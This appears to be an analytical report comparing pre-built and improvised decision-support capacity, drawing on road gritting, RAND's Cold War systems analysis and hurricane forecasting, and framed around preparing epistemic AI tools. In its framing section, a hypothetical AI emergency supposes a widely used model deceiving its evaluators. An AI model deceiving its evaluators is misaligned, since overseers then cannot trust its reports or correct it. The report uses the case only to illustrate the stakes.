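# Decision-support capacity built before crises and capacity improvised during them

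## What decision-support capacity is and why its timing matters

Decision-support capacity is the data, models, people, routines and channels that turn evidence into advice a decision-maker can use. The United States National Hurricane Center forecasts every tropical cyclone in its area every six hours, up to five days ahead, and its staff measure the forecast errors at the end of each season. By contrast, in February 2020, Dorigatti, Okell and colleagues at Imperial College London had to estimate the lethality of a new coronavirus partly from ten infections among about 750 passengers on four evacuation flights out of Wuhan (*Report 4*, 2020).

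The hurricane forecasters work with standing capacity, which people build and exercise before a crisis. Much of what the Imperial team used was improvised capacity, which people assemble after a crisis has begun. Both produced advice that governments could use, so improvising does not prove failure. It is harder to determine what each kind of capacity can and cannot deliver.

The National Research Council's *Informing Decisions in a Changing Climate*, a 2009 study of how governments might adapt to warming, defined decision support as organized efforts to produce and spread information and to help people use it. By that definition, even an excellent forecast does not count as decision support if it never reaches the person making the decision.

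### Seven components

A local council that salts its roads in winter runs a small decision-support system every night. It needs the same seven components a government needs in a larger emergency. They are easier to see here because the stakes are modest and the routine is well established.

The council needs a data stream, a supply of measurements that keeps arriving without anyone asking for it. Bradford, in the north of England, installed a network of road-surface temperature sensors in the 2025–26 season, according to Bradford Council's *Highway Maintenance Winter Service Operational Plan*. The council also needs a model, a method for using those measurements to estimate something nobody has measured yet, such as the temperature of the road at five in the morning. People without a model rely on rules of thumb, which can be wrong. Lambeth Council's *When do we grit?* warns residents that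 frost on a car is a misleading guide, because roads hold heat longer than vehicles do.

Trained people have to read the output. Buckinghamshire Council's *Winter Service Policy* assigns this to a rota of decision-makers, one for the north of the county and one for the south, who know the forecast system and decide together what to do each night.

Agreed formats and scoring are less visible. Under Carmarthenshire County Council's *Highways Adverse Weather & Winter Service Plan*, duty officers enter each day's decision as one of a fixed set of numbered levels, so the people who act on it don't have to interpret a paragraph of prose. Level 0, for example, means no action and drivers stood down. To score a forecast, someone compares the predicted temperature with the sensor reading the next morning, using a method that everyone accepted beforehand.

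A decision threshold is a rule, agreed in advance, that links a measured or forecast value to an action. Lambeth sends out its gritting lorries only if the road surface could fall below 1°C. The council settled on that temperature before winter, when staff were not tired or dealing with icy roads. PreventionWeb's *Anticipatory action* describes how humanitarian agencies also use thresholds, securing funds and a response plan ahead of time that become available as soon as a forecast crosses the agreed level.

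Advice then needs a channel to whoever decides or acts on it. Carmarthenshire's officers normally log the gritting decision before 2 p.m. The log goes by e-mail to the emergency services, neighbouring authorities and the Welsh Government, and control-room staff check that it has gone to the right people. Such channels are far from universal. *Using “outbreak science” to strengthen the use of models during epidemics* (Rivers, Chretien and colleagues, 2019) cites an evaluation of 39 influenza practitioners in three American public health organisations, of whom only about one in five communicated directly with epidemic modellers.

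The last component is trust earned through use. A duty officer who has worked with the same road forecast for ten winters knows roughly when to believe it, and will send drivers out at two in the morning without debate. The same officer will reasonably hesitate to act on a better forecast if it comes from an unknown supplier on the worst night of the year.

Other breakdowns are coarser. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines an *early warning system* as having four elements: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication of warnings, and preparedness to respond. *How does policy modelling work in practice?* (Hadley, Rich and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with modellers, advisers and officials about COVID-19 and also identifies four: data, systems, communication and relationships. Using seven components lets us treat scoring, thresholds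 and trust separately, which is useful because an organisation can have good data and good models and still lack any of them. UNDRR warns that failure in one component, or poor coordination between components, can bring down the whole system. This applies to either scheme, so spending money on a better model achieves little where the communication channel is broken.

### A scale from standing to improvised capacity

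Decision-support capacity ranges from standing to improvised, and few real cases are entirely one or the other. The Imperial estimate was a mixture. Wighton and van Elsland (2020) recount in *Coronavirus fatality rate estimated by Imperial scientists* that the researchers belonged to an established centre and reused statistical methods from the SARS epidemic of 2003, while staff and students pieced together the data from hundreds of media reports and public health websites. A single crisis can combine decades-old models with week-old data feeds and no agreed thresholds. Judging the whole response as prepared or unprepared hides these differences, so the comparison has to be made component by component.

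Timing matters because some components take longer to build than others. Enough volunteers can gather data in days, and programmers can adapt an existing model in weeks. But a record of one hundred scored nights takes one hundred nights, whatever the budget. The National Hurricane Center has digital records of its 24-hour forecasts from 1954 onwards, and nobody could produce the equivalent for a new hazard in the month it appeared. People can write down a threshold in an afternoon, but agreeing on one is harder once a crisis has started, because they then know who will lose out if they act.

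A few months before COVID-19 appeared, Rivers and colleagues observed that modelling had influenced the responses to SARS, the 2009 influenza pandemic and chikungunya, but that few if any investments in permanent capability had followed. They urged governments to use the time between epidemics to build models and working relationships, practising on routine disease data. In *Improving modelling for epidemic response* (2025), a group of British modellers suggests that this work is neglected because nobody can justify spending attention on structural problems during an outbreak, and afterwards those problems have to compete with all the other work people put off during the emergency.

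Research published since the pandemic has repeated the same recommendation. *How mathematical modelling can inform outbreak response vaccination* (2024) argues that modelling capacity and relationships should ideally be in place before an outbreak, so that analysis can keep pace with the disease. Hadley and colleagues interviewed 27 people from 13 countries and jurisdictions and found that many networks between scientists and policymakers had been ad hoc. They call for more standing capacity in some countries.

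This literature should be read with some caution because most of it was written by modellers, who benefit from secure funding for modelling. Of the 27 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed, 15 were modellers. Their study also left out countries where national governments made little or no use of models, and it describes how advice systems worked without trying to explain why some countries fared better than others. It is good evidence that improvisation was common and that many of those involved found it painful, but it doesn't establish that countries with more standing capacity made better decisions.

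Standing capacity also has drawbacks. It needs money even in years without a crisis, and its builders have to guess what the next crisis will look like. If they build a network of road sensors and the next crisis is a flood, the sensors may be of little use.

### The vocabulary of forecasting

A few terms come up wherever people make or judge forecasts, and the winter road example can illustrate all of them. The numbers that follow are invented.

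Suppose a forecaster says at noon that a road will cool to −1°C overnight. This is a *forecast*, a statement of what the forecaster expects to happen, and anyone can score it against the outcome. If the road sensor's lowest reading that night is 0°C, the error is one degree.

A *scenario* is a statement of what would happen under stated assumptions, such as "If the council leaves this road unsalted, there will be four crashes." If the council then salts the road, nobody can score the scenario directly, because its assumption no longer holds. People often confuse scenarios with forecasts, and this damages reputations. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a figure of up to 1.4 million cases, which assumed no additional interventions and no change in how communities behaved. Rivers and colleagues call this figure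 a forecast, as many people did, but its stated assumptions made it a scenario. The international response then accelerated, possibly in part because of the figure, so a lower final count could not show that the modellers had been wrong.

Judging a forecast requires a *baseline*, a simple forecast that a useful one must beat. For the road, it might be "tonight will be as cold as last night". *Skill* is the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than the baseline's. If the forecaster misses by 1.5 degrees on average over a winter and the baseline misses by 2, the skill is 25 per cent. A forecaster who does worse than the baseline has negative skill.

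The World Meteorological Organization's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* points out that skill is worth measuring because forecasts can become more accurate simply because the weather has become easier to forecast. In a winter of steady temperatures, the baseline's errors shrink along with everyone else's, so the skill score does not overstate the forecaster's ability.

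An *ensemble* is a forecast that combines several models, or several runs of one model. The −1°C in the example might be the average of three models whose outputs were −3, −1 and +1. Averaging helps when models err in different directions, since their errors partly cancel. A wide spread between the outputs is a sign that the night's temperature is hard to predict.

Many forecasts are stated as probabilities, which need their own test. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Meteorologists call it "reliability", as the Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* does. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of ice on one hundred nights, ice should form on about thirty of them. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, though. In a town where three winter nights in ten are icy, a forecaster could announce 30 per cent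 every night and be perfectly calibrated without helping the council choose which nights to salt.

A *track record*, finally, is an archive of forecasts that people made before the outcome and scored after it. The order matters because a model that reproduces last winter's temperatures may have been adjusted to fit them. Keeping such an archive takes some care even in a mature field. Until 2005, the forecast in a special advisory, issued between the regular ones, overwrote the original in the National Hurricane Center's database. The Center has kept both since then.

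### Epistemic AI and the claim under test

Epistemic AI means AI systems and tools meant to help people find out what is true, forecast, and weigh decisions. Examples would include an automated forecaster with a public track record, a system that checks the claims in a briefing paper, and one that sets out the likely effects of a policy for a minister. An AI emergency is a fast-moving situation caused by AI systems or their development, in which people must make costly or irreversible decisions under uncertainty. For instance, a company might discover that a model it uses widely has been deceiving its evaluators, and a government might have two days to decide whether to order a shutdown.

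Speed makes such a case hard. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a period in which AI research labour compresses a century of technological progress into a decade. To show the effect on decisions, they imagine twentieth-century history happening ten times as fast, with the Cuban Missile Crisis lasting 31 hours.

This report tests the claim that AI tools for reasoning should be ready and trusted before the most dangerous period of AI development, because people cannot assemble them well during it. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, an organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, Lukas Finnveden argued for investing early and letting AI systems start to build a track record. Researchers at Forethought have since developed the case. MacAskill and Moorhouse want such tools "in wide use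 by the time the intelligence explosion is underway", and *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends working to speed up their arrival. The opposing view is that better AI will make these tools quick to build later, so early versions are largely wasted effort. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) accepts much of this argument about building the tools, but argues that earning trust, getting people to adopt the tools and checking them against the truth will remain difficult.

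The two sides disagree mostly about which of the seven components will stay slow to make when AI can do much of the work. Past crises cannot settle that, but they show how long each component took when people had to make it. For a hurricane, a reactor accident or a banking collapse, one can ask what existed beforehand, what people had to make once the crisis had begun, how long that took, what the advice changed, and what failed.

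It is usually hardest to establish what the advice changed. Even in the case of Ebola, Rivers and colleagues write only that the projections "likely contributed" to a faster response, since governments might have acted anyway. Failures are easier to trace because inquiries follow them and publish documents. The historical record is therefore more detailed about capacity that failed than about capacity that worked.

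## Cold War systems analysis

Systems analysis is a method of comparing courses of action by their costs, effects and risks. Researchers developed it in the late 1940s and 1950s at RAND, an organisation that the United States Air Force paid to study hypothetical wars. RAND gave the Air Force a large standing capacity, with analysts, models, data and access to senior officers in place years before the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Its researchers changed how the Air Force thought about protecting its nuclear bombers, and in 1961 several took senior posts in the Pentagon. It is less clear that their method helped anyone during a crisis.

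### From operations research to systems analysis

During the Second World War, scientists working for the Allied forces practised operations research, looking for better ways to use existing equipment. A typical problem was how deep a charge dropped on a submarine should explode. As the war ended, General Hap Arnold, commander of the US Army Air Forces, wanted to keep civilian scientists involved in military planning. His service signed a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company on 1 March 1946 to house an independent group of civilians, as Vick and Ashby recount in *Winning the Battle of the Airfields* (2021). The group, called Project RAND, became a separate non-profit corporation in 1948.

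RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), a collection of anniversary essays, describes terms that gave RAND ready access to decision-makers, as much freedom as possible to choose its own subjects, and a broad mandate that emphasized long-term problems. The Air Force was therefore paying for access to decision-makers and data as well as for analysts. Although the mandate emphasized long-term problems, one of the first assignments was urgent. Major General Curtis LeMay gave the project three weeks to report on whether satellites were feasible, because the Navy had commissioned reports on the same subject. RAND delivered its report two days before the Navy's document arrived.

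Analysts soon faced larger questions that were harder to answer with wartime methods. Around 1950, Edwin Paxson led a study of a bombing campaign against the Soviet Union. INFORMS, the American professional society for operations research, describes his report as the first major application of systems analysis and the source of its name. Edward Barlow then led a study of how to defend the United States against air attack. He drew a flow chart of the problem and assigned experts to each box, drawing on radar, fighter design, bombing tactics and more than a dozen other specialties. Some of the weapons did not exist yet, so the teams had to compare combinations of aircraft, defences and tactics.

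They also had to work out what each combination was for. Albert Wohlstetter, who led RAND's work on bomber bases, made this point in a lecture to Air Force officers, *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (1958). He distinguished systems analysis from building models. An analyst also has to frame the question, invent alternatives worth comparing and relate the results to the decision, and the objective may change during the analysis.

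His example was the B-36 bomber, which planners conceived in April 1941 as a way to reach Germany if Britain fell. By 1943 Britain was safe, and the B-36 became insurance against failure in the Pacific. After the war it became a hedge against foreign governments refusing to provide bases. An analyst who had found the best aircraft for the 1941 objective would have solved a problem that no longer existed by 1943.

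Wohlstetter also described how the Air Force had told contractors to place the buildings on an air base close together, within fire-safety limits, to save on roads and plumbing. This was reasonable until an enemy had atomic bombs, after which the close spacing made the base easier to destroy.

### The study of strategic air bases

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help choose locations for new overseas bomber bases. The Air Force's main bomber, the B-47, could fly out about 1,750 nautical miles and return without refuelling, but the nearest American bases were at least 3,300 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. The Air Force planned to keep most of its roughly 1,600 B-47s on 30 bases in the United States. When war began, the bombers would move to about 70 overseas bases and fight from there.

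According to RAND's anniversary essays, Air Force planners expected Wohlstetter's team to recommend what would make the bombers most effective in a first strike, because they assumed they would have enough warning to launch before the Soviet Union did. The team instead asked what would survive if the Soviet Union struck first. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and any base close enough to make attacks on Soviet targets easy was also within easy reach of Soviet aircraft.

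In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) analysed bomber basing in terms of four distances: from the base to its targets, to good entry points through Soviet defences, to its source of supplies, and to the airfields from which the enemy could attack it. Moving a base improved some distances and worsened others. The team compared four ways of basing the bombers between 1956 and 1961.

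| Basing system | Wartime operation | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | Bombers fly from bases near the Soviet Union | Moderate cost against a small Soviet attack, much higher against a large one |
| Intermediate overseas bases | Bombers fly from foreign bases farther back | Worst result, with long flights and little gain in safety |
| American bases with air refuelling | Tanker aircraft refuel bombers on the way | Less vulnerable, but tankers consume much of the budget |
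| American bases with ground refuelling | Bombers stop briefly at overseas bases | Lowest cost, and least affected by the size of the Soviet attack |

The team first compared costs at different ranges. A B-47 force that relied on tankers cost three times as much at a radius of 3,600 nautical miles as it did at its unrefuelled radius, and ten times as much at 5,200. Adding an overseas refuelling base cost far less, about 15 per cent of the three-year cost of buying and operating a wing of B-47s in the United States. The team then costed a whole summer campaign to destroy 80 per cent of a set of Soviet industrial targets. Refuelling in the air made the campaign 3.2 times as expensive as refuelling on the ground.

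The team next estimated how many bombers would survive a Soviet attack. With the defences planned for 1956, a surprise attack using 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers on bases in the United States. With adequate warning, crews could fly the aircraft away and losses would fall below 20 per cent. Crews overseas would rarely have time to do this, because five-sixths of the planned foreign bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor. A bomber that stopped at such a base for two or three hours to refuel was much harder to hit on the ground than one stationed there.

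The team also tried to rescue the overseas system by adding radar, interceptors and blast protection. These raised the cost of each bomber bought by 30 per cent but lowered the cost of each bomber that survived by 35 per cent, which means they roughly doubled the share of bombers surviving (1.30 / 0.65 = 2). The defences therefore looked worthwhile only if planners counted surviving bombers rather than bombers bought. But when the team assumed four times as many Soviet bombs and twice as many Soviet bombers, the cost of the improved overseas system rose to that of the air-refuelled one.

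Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended that bombers be evacuated automatically whenever a continuous statistical evaluation of unidentified aircraft on radar crossed a set threshold. They wanted this threshold to be lower than the one for a full air-defence alert, perhaps low enough to send the crews into the air two or three times a year. The false alarms would then serve as practice.

The summary of the 1954 report gives the relative costs of different systems. It does not contain the saving of about a billion dollars that popular accounts often credit to the study. Calculating a saving from the relative costs would require knowing what the Air Force would otherwise have built.

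The work took years, even with an established organisation and a willing client. According to RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), the study began in the summer of 1951, sped up in 1952 at the request of General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, and finished its first phase in 1953. RAND then briefed officers throughout the Air Staff, which produced its own analysis of the findings that September. By early 1954, about two and a half years after the work began, the Air Force was moving away from relying entirely on overseas operating bases for its medium bombers. Wohlstetter and colleagues attributed the revisions to the growing Soviet stockpile, so the study was not the only cause.

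The Air Force also did not adopt the system the RAND team preferred, choosing refuelling in the air instead. Vick and Ashby explain that its leaders worried less about cost, because they expected the government to pay for nuclear forces, and that LeMay wanted more long-range B-52 bombers and freedom from overseas bases. The Soviet hydrogen bomb had also made forward refuelling bases more vulnerable. The team's 1954 report called a force wholly dependent on air refuelling undesirable wherever bombers could refuel on the ground. RAND's anniversary essays obscure this by presenting greater reliance on tankers as part of the team's solution.

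The study's main achievement was to persuade officials that they had an urgent problem. Vick and Ashby also credit it with supplying data on the system the Air Force eventually chose, which an analysis of only the preferred option would not have provided. But in 1956 RAND warned that the planned force still had many major vulnerabilities, and recommended some fifty measures that would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence.

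All these estimates were scenarios for a war that never happened, so RAND never acquired a track record. Officers had to judge the work by its detail, its reasoning and their experience of the people presenting it. They could come to trust a team this way, but they could not tell if a persuasive team was consistently wrong.

### Into the Pentagon in 1961

Robert McNamara left his job as president of the Ford Motor Company to become Secretary of Defense in January 1961. Just before taking office, he read *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, by the RAND economists Charles Hitch and Roland McKean. According to RAND's anniversary essays, the book led him to recruit Hitch, Alain Enthoven and Henry Rowen, a co-author of the basing study. Hitch took charge of the defence budget, and Enthoven worked under him on systems analysis. Journalists called McNamara's young civilian analysts the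 Whiz Kids.

These people had already worked together before taking office. *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1959) lists Hitch, Enthoven and William Kaufmann, a political scientist who would also advise McNamara, among the colleagues who criticised the paper and advised on it.

Kaufmann spent 1959 and 1960 developing a briefing on counterforce, a strategy of aiming first at an enemy's nuclear forces, sparing its cities, and keeping weapons in reserve to threaten those cities later. The briefing grew out of an Air Force study that Barlow led. Kaufmann presented it to McNamara in February 1961, weeks after McNamara took office. McNamara publicly outlined a version of the strategy in 1962 but later moved away from it.

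Hitch's main innovation was the planning-programming-budgeting system. Previously each armed service had prepared its own budget under headings such as personnel and construction, which made it hard to see what the country was spending on, say, nuclear retaliation. Under the new system, officials began with planning, in which they set objectives and examined alternative ways to meet them. In programming, they grouped forces by mission, whichever service owned them, and projected their costs over several years. A long-range bomber now had to compete with a submarine-launched missile that did a similar job. In budgeting, officials turned the next year of the programme into a request for money.

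Hitch's staff introduced the system in 1961, in time for the fiscal year 1963 budget. They could move so quickly because RAND had spent more than a decade developing the methods and training people to use them. According to INFORMS, RAND had also taught systems analysis to officers and civilian officials in intensive five-day courses in 1955 and 1959. McNamara could hire experienced analysts in weeks, but training them would have taken longer. A disadvantage of hiring so quickly was that the analysts came from one circle of colleagues and brought their shared assumptions into government.

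### Berlin, Cuba and the use of analysis in a crisis

The basing study took years, and the new budget system followed an annual calendar, but a president might have two weeks to respond to a crisis. Two confrontations early in the Kennedy administration show how much of RAND's capacity was usable in that time.

In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, renewed his threat to Western access to West Berlin. In July Kennedy received a paper by Thomas Schelling, an economist who had recently worked at RAND, on nuclear strategy in a Berlin conflict. In August East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. The existing American plan for nuclear war called for an enormous attack on the Soviet Union and its allies. In early September Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, sent General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, a memorandum outlining a much smaller first strike against Soviet long-range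 nuclear forces. Rowen helped with the work.

People from RAND contributed during the Berlin crisis. They drew on years of thinking about bombers and Soviet defences, but they analysed a particular contingency quickly, without the broad comparison of alternatives that had distinguished the basing study. In this report's terms, it was improvised analysis by people with standing expertise. Kennedy never ordered such a strike, and it is difficult to show that the memorandum changed how he handled Berlin.

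Intelligence made a clearer difference to what Kennedy knew in 1961. In the late 1950s the columnist Joseph Alsop had predicted that the Soviet Union would have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960 and 1,500 by 1963. Vick and Ashby report that it had none in 1960, four in 1961 and 100 in 1963. The Air Force kept arguing that the Soviet force was large after Kennedy took office, but in November 1961 he concluded that the evidence was against this. Photographs from reconnaissance satellites were an important part of that evidence. RAND's engineers had helped develop the idea of such satellites, but the photographs supplied data that systems analysis needs and cannot produce.

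The division was sharper during the Cuban missile crisis. On 14 October 1962 a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and photographic interpreters identified them the next day. Kennedy assembled a group of advisers, later known as the ExComm, to decide what to do. On 16 October McNamara told the group that the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the missiles substantially changed the strategic balance, but that he personally thought they did not change it at all. McNamara was the official most closely associated with systems analysis, yet he was offering his own judgement on a question that RAND had studied for a decade.

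Some numerical estimates did matter. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney, who commanded the Air Force's tactical aircraft, told Kennedy that even a large air strike was not certain to destroy every missile. His estimate concerned what existing aircraft could do against known targets, which made it closer to wartime operations research than to systems analysis. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, joined staff groups working for the ExComm, so people from RAND were again present. But on the recordings of the main meetings, the advisers mostly argue about Soviet intentions, allied reactions and the risks of attacking. Kennedy's choice of a naval blockade came out of that improvised deliberation.

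Systems analysis may have affected the Cuban crisis indirectly. During the crisis, the Strategic Air Command, which operated the nuclear bombers, scattered its B-47s among additional airfields and kept some B-52s in the air. In 1956 RAND had urged it to prepare alternate airfields so that surviving bombers could still strike after an attack. The Air Force already had its own evacuation plan when the basing study appeared, so RAND's contribution to these preparations is uncertain. If the studies helped, it was by shaping bases and procedures that commanders could use without consulting an analyst.

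The evidence from both crises suggests that systems analysis was used mainly for decisions about procurement and military posture. Its contribution during the crises was trained people whom officials could call on at short notice.

### Criticisms and replies

One criticism of RAND is that it depended on its sponsor, the Air Force, which provided most of its early money and much of its information. According to RAND's own essays, its managers worried about challenging clients, and the Air Staff delayed the release of a study of limited nuclear war because its results contradicted accepted thinking. RAND's defenders can point to the basing study, in which the researchers rejected the question their sponsor had asked and kept pressing an unwelcome answer.

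That defence is only partly convincing. Wohlstetter and his colleagues questioned where to put the bombers, but their campaign analyses covered only the bombers the Air Force already planned to buy. In 1956 RAND stated that its work could not help decide whether the country needed more B-52s or fewer. A sponsor without bombers might have asked whether to depend on them at all. This criticism applies more to building capacity before a crisis than to systems analysis, because whoever pays for standing capacity usually has interests of its own. The same problem affects the historical evidence, since RAND or the Air Force published most of the detailed accounts of the basing study's influence.

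Another criticism is that analysts neglected what they could not count. INFORMS concedes that typical systems analyses of the 1950s and early 1960s often left out political, psychological and organisational effects altogether. The dispute over foreign bases is one example. Smith (1959), in *Overseas Bases in Unlimited War*, accepted that missiles were making these bases more vulnerable but denied that this made them less valuable, since bases at home were becoming more vulnerable too. In RAND's *On the Value of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter replied to General Smith that he considered the bases indispensable but had analysed only their role in supporting the deterrent force, setting aside their other military, political and economic roles.

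This answers the charge that Wohlstetter wanted to abandon the bases, but it does not help an official who has to weigh all those roles at once. The weakness lies in how RAND then practised the method, and a standing organisation can correct it by hiring different people and asking broader questions. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2015) describes how Andrew Marshall, who joined RAND in 1949, developed an understanding of organisational behaviour there that shaped his later work. From 1973 he directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment.

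Uncertainty was harder to deal with. The basing team tested different levels of Soviet strength and preferred a system that performed well across them. But in its main cost comparisons, the team assumed that planners knew their future losses and could buy exactly the right number of reserve aircraft. Wohlstetter and colleagues admitted this was unrealistic, but argued that correcting it would make the rival systems look even worse.

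Some of the basing team's advice would expire within a few years because the threat was changing. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954), a first look at intercontinental missiles, appeared in the same year as the full basing report. It concluded that the defences planned or recommended for the 1950s would be entirely ineffective against a missile that arrived with essentially no warning, and that the Soviet Union might have such a missile by the end of the decade. This is a real drawback of preparing for a particular danger, but the team's ability to analyse defences outlasted the specific defences it had recommended. The people who had prepared for bombers were also among those who recognised the missile problem early, and by 1956 RAND was recommending shelters against missile attack.

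Vietnam did the most damage to the reputation of systems analysis. McNamara became associated with measuring the war's progress by statistics such as enemy dead, which field units had reasons to exaggerate. Enthoven later replied that his office had little influence over strategy in Vietnam and that the war had suffered from too little systematic analysis. He was defending his own record, but what is known of RAND's work partly supports him. According to INFORMS, RAND published more than 500 reports related to the war, of which relatively few appear to have involved operations research. Those that did were mostly narrow, including a statistical study of crop spraying and a mathematical method for choosing which supply routes to attack.

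Such studies could improve part of the war effort without establishing whether the whole effort could succeed. The basing team had been able to count surviving bombers, which was close to what the Air Force wanted. In Vietnam the United States wanted a South Vietnamese government that could survive, and the number of enemy dead was a poor measure of that, however well prepared the analysts were. Some RAND analysts questioned the larger purpose of the war, and some argued for withdrawal, but Pentagon officials were not obliged to follow their advice, even though RAND had had access to the Pentagon for years.

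## Weather and hurricane forecasting

Unlike RAND's analysts, weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right. The National Hurricane Center has a track record going back seven decades. In 2025 its forecasters began using an AI model, which tested how an established organisation handles a new tool.

### From hand calculation to routine forecasts

In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather by solving the equations that govern the atmosphere, an approach now called numerical weather prediction. The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson tried it by hand during the First World War. He took six weeks to calculate how the air pressure at one point would change over a few hours, and the answer was completely unrealistic. NOAA's *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction* describes the hall he then imagined, where 64,000 people would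 do the arithmetic fast enough to keep pace with the weather.

Electronic computers made the hall unnecessary. In March 1950 five meteorologists travelled to an army laboratory in Maryland to use ENIAC, a 30-ton machine that broke down every few hours. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) recounts that they worked for 33 days and nights, punched about 100,000 cards and produced four forecasts. Each forecast covered 24 hours and took about 24 hours to compute. The team used a single equation that treats the atmosphere as one flat layer, in which each parcel of air keeps its total spin as it moves.

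Lynch reran the four forecasts and scored them against persistence, the assumption that the weather map will not change. Persistence did as well as the computer or better in most cases when measured by the typical size of the error. But all four forecasts had some skill on a score for how well a forecast captures the important gradients on the map, and three were substantially better than persistence. Someone using only the first measure in 1950 might have concluded that the method did not work.

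Routine computer forecasting followed quickly. The Swedish air force's weather service began regular forecasts in December 1954, according to *Before 1955*, a history of early numerical models. In the United States, the Weather Bureau, Air Force and Navy set up a joint unit in 1954. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *When did computer-based weather forecasts begin?* (2020) dates the unit's first operational forecast to 6 May 1955.

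The unit's computer forecasts were at first worse than the ones people were already drawing by hand, but it issued them twice a day. NOAA credits this routine with quickly exposing faults in the models and forcing practical repairs. The forecasts began to show useful skill by 1958, but took well over a decade to become more accurate than those made by human forecasters. An agency that waited until computer forecasts were good before using them would have missed the practice that improved them.

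During the 1960s and 1970s, faster computers and weather satellites let modellers extend their forecasts from the Northern Hemisphere to the whole globe. The first global model in the United States became operational in 1974. Small errors in the measured state of the atmosphere grow as a forecast runs, so modellers later added ensembles, in which they run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions.

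Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center have tended to practise longer-range forecasts before releasing them. According to the center's chronology, they began making four- and five-day forecasts in 2001 but did not publish them until 2003. In 2018 they started making six- and seven-day forecasts, again without releasing them to the public. Staff can build a track record this way before anyone uses the forecasts to plan an evacuation.

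NOAA also funded the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program, which started in 2009. It aimed to improve the model guidance reaching the Center by 20 per cent within five years and 50 per cent within ten, for both the path and the strength of storms (Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program, 2010). NOAA's *The Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program* (2021) put the improvement at 25 per cent after twelve years. Anderson, Poyer and Komaromi (2024), in *A Summary of Recent Achievements and Future Strategic Planning*, reported that the programme had met its original goals. All these figures come from people connected with the programme, but even by their account the larger goal took more than ten years.

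### One six-hour cycle

The Center's forecasters have three hours to publish a forecast in the cycle that begins at 1200 Coordinated Universal Time (8 a.m. in Miami in summer). They first estimate where the storm is and how strong its winds are, using satellite images and, for some storms, aircraft measurements.

They then turn to the models, some of which are not ready in time. The Global Forecast System (GFS), the main American global model, does not finish its 1200 run until about 1600, an hour after the forecast is due. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report, 2025 Hurricane Season*, call this a late model and explain that forecasters get around the delay by using the 0600 run, which includes a prediction of where the storm would be at 1200. If that prediction was 20 miles too far west, software shifts the predicted track east so that it starts from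 the storm's observed position. This adjusted version is called an early model because forecasters have it before the deadline.

Forecasters next look at a consensus, which combines the forecasts of several models. The simplest kind is an average. The corrected consensus from the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program gives more weight to models that have been more accurate in the past and is meant to correct their systematic errors. If a model usually places storms too far east, for example, the correction moves its forecast west. These corrections require an archive of the model's earlier errors.

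The forecaster then decides how closely to follow this guidance. A model's predicted track may swing sharply from one run to the next, so forecasters usually move the official track gradually until they are sure the change is real. County officials who have begun an evacuation cannot easily reverse it every six hours. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, explains that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency.

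The Center publishes the advisory at 1500, with predicted positions and wind speeds for the next five days. It also draws a cone around the track. For each forecast time, staff draw a circle around the predicted position, large enough to contain two-thirds of the Center's errors from the previous five years, and the cone encloses the area these circles sweep out. For the Atlantic in 2026, the circle has a radius of 62 nautical miles (115 kilometres) at 48 hours and 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) at five days. If past errors are a good guide, the storm's centre will be outside the circle about a third of the time.

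The same archive is used to calculate the probability that strong winds will reach a particular town. Rappaport (2011) describes a program that generates 1,000 alternative versions of each forecast by sampling the Center's recent errors. A town's probability is the share of those versions in which strong winds reach it.

Forecasters issue a public watch about 48 hours before they expect tropical-storm-force winds or a storm surge, and a warning about 36 hours before. These lead times work as decision thresholds because emergency managers know in advance what each alert means and roughly how long they will have to act.

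The Center can also seek more data when a forecast is difficult. In September 2025 two neighbouring storms, Humberto and Imelda, threatened to affect each other's paths. Reinhart reports in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that crews flew around both storms on the same flight, which nobody had tried before, to give the models more observations. Over the five seasons to 2025, the Center's track forecasts were more accurate when American watches or warnings were in effect. Cangialosi and colleagues attribute this to the extra data that aircraft and other sources provide for storms near land.

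### How the Center scores its forecasts

After the season, the Center's staff use all the available data to reconstruct each storm's path and strength, a record they call the best track. A forecast's track error is the distance between the predicted position and the best-track position at the same time. Staff score a forecast only if the system was a tropical cyclone both when they made the forecast and at the time it was for, so a five-day forecast for a storm that dissipated on day three does not count at day five.

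To calculate skill, they compare the error with that of a baseline called CLIPER5, short for climatology and persistence. This model uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but has no information about the present state of the atmosphere. The formula is:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

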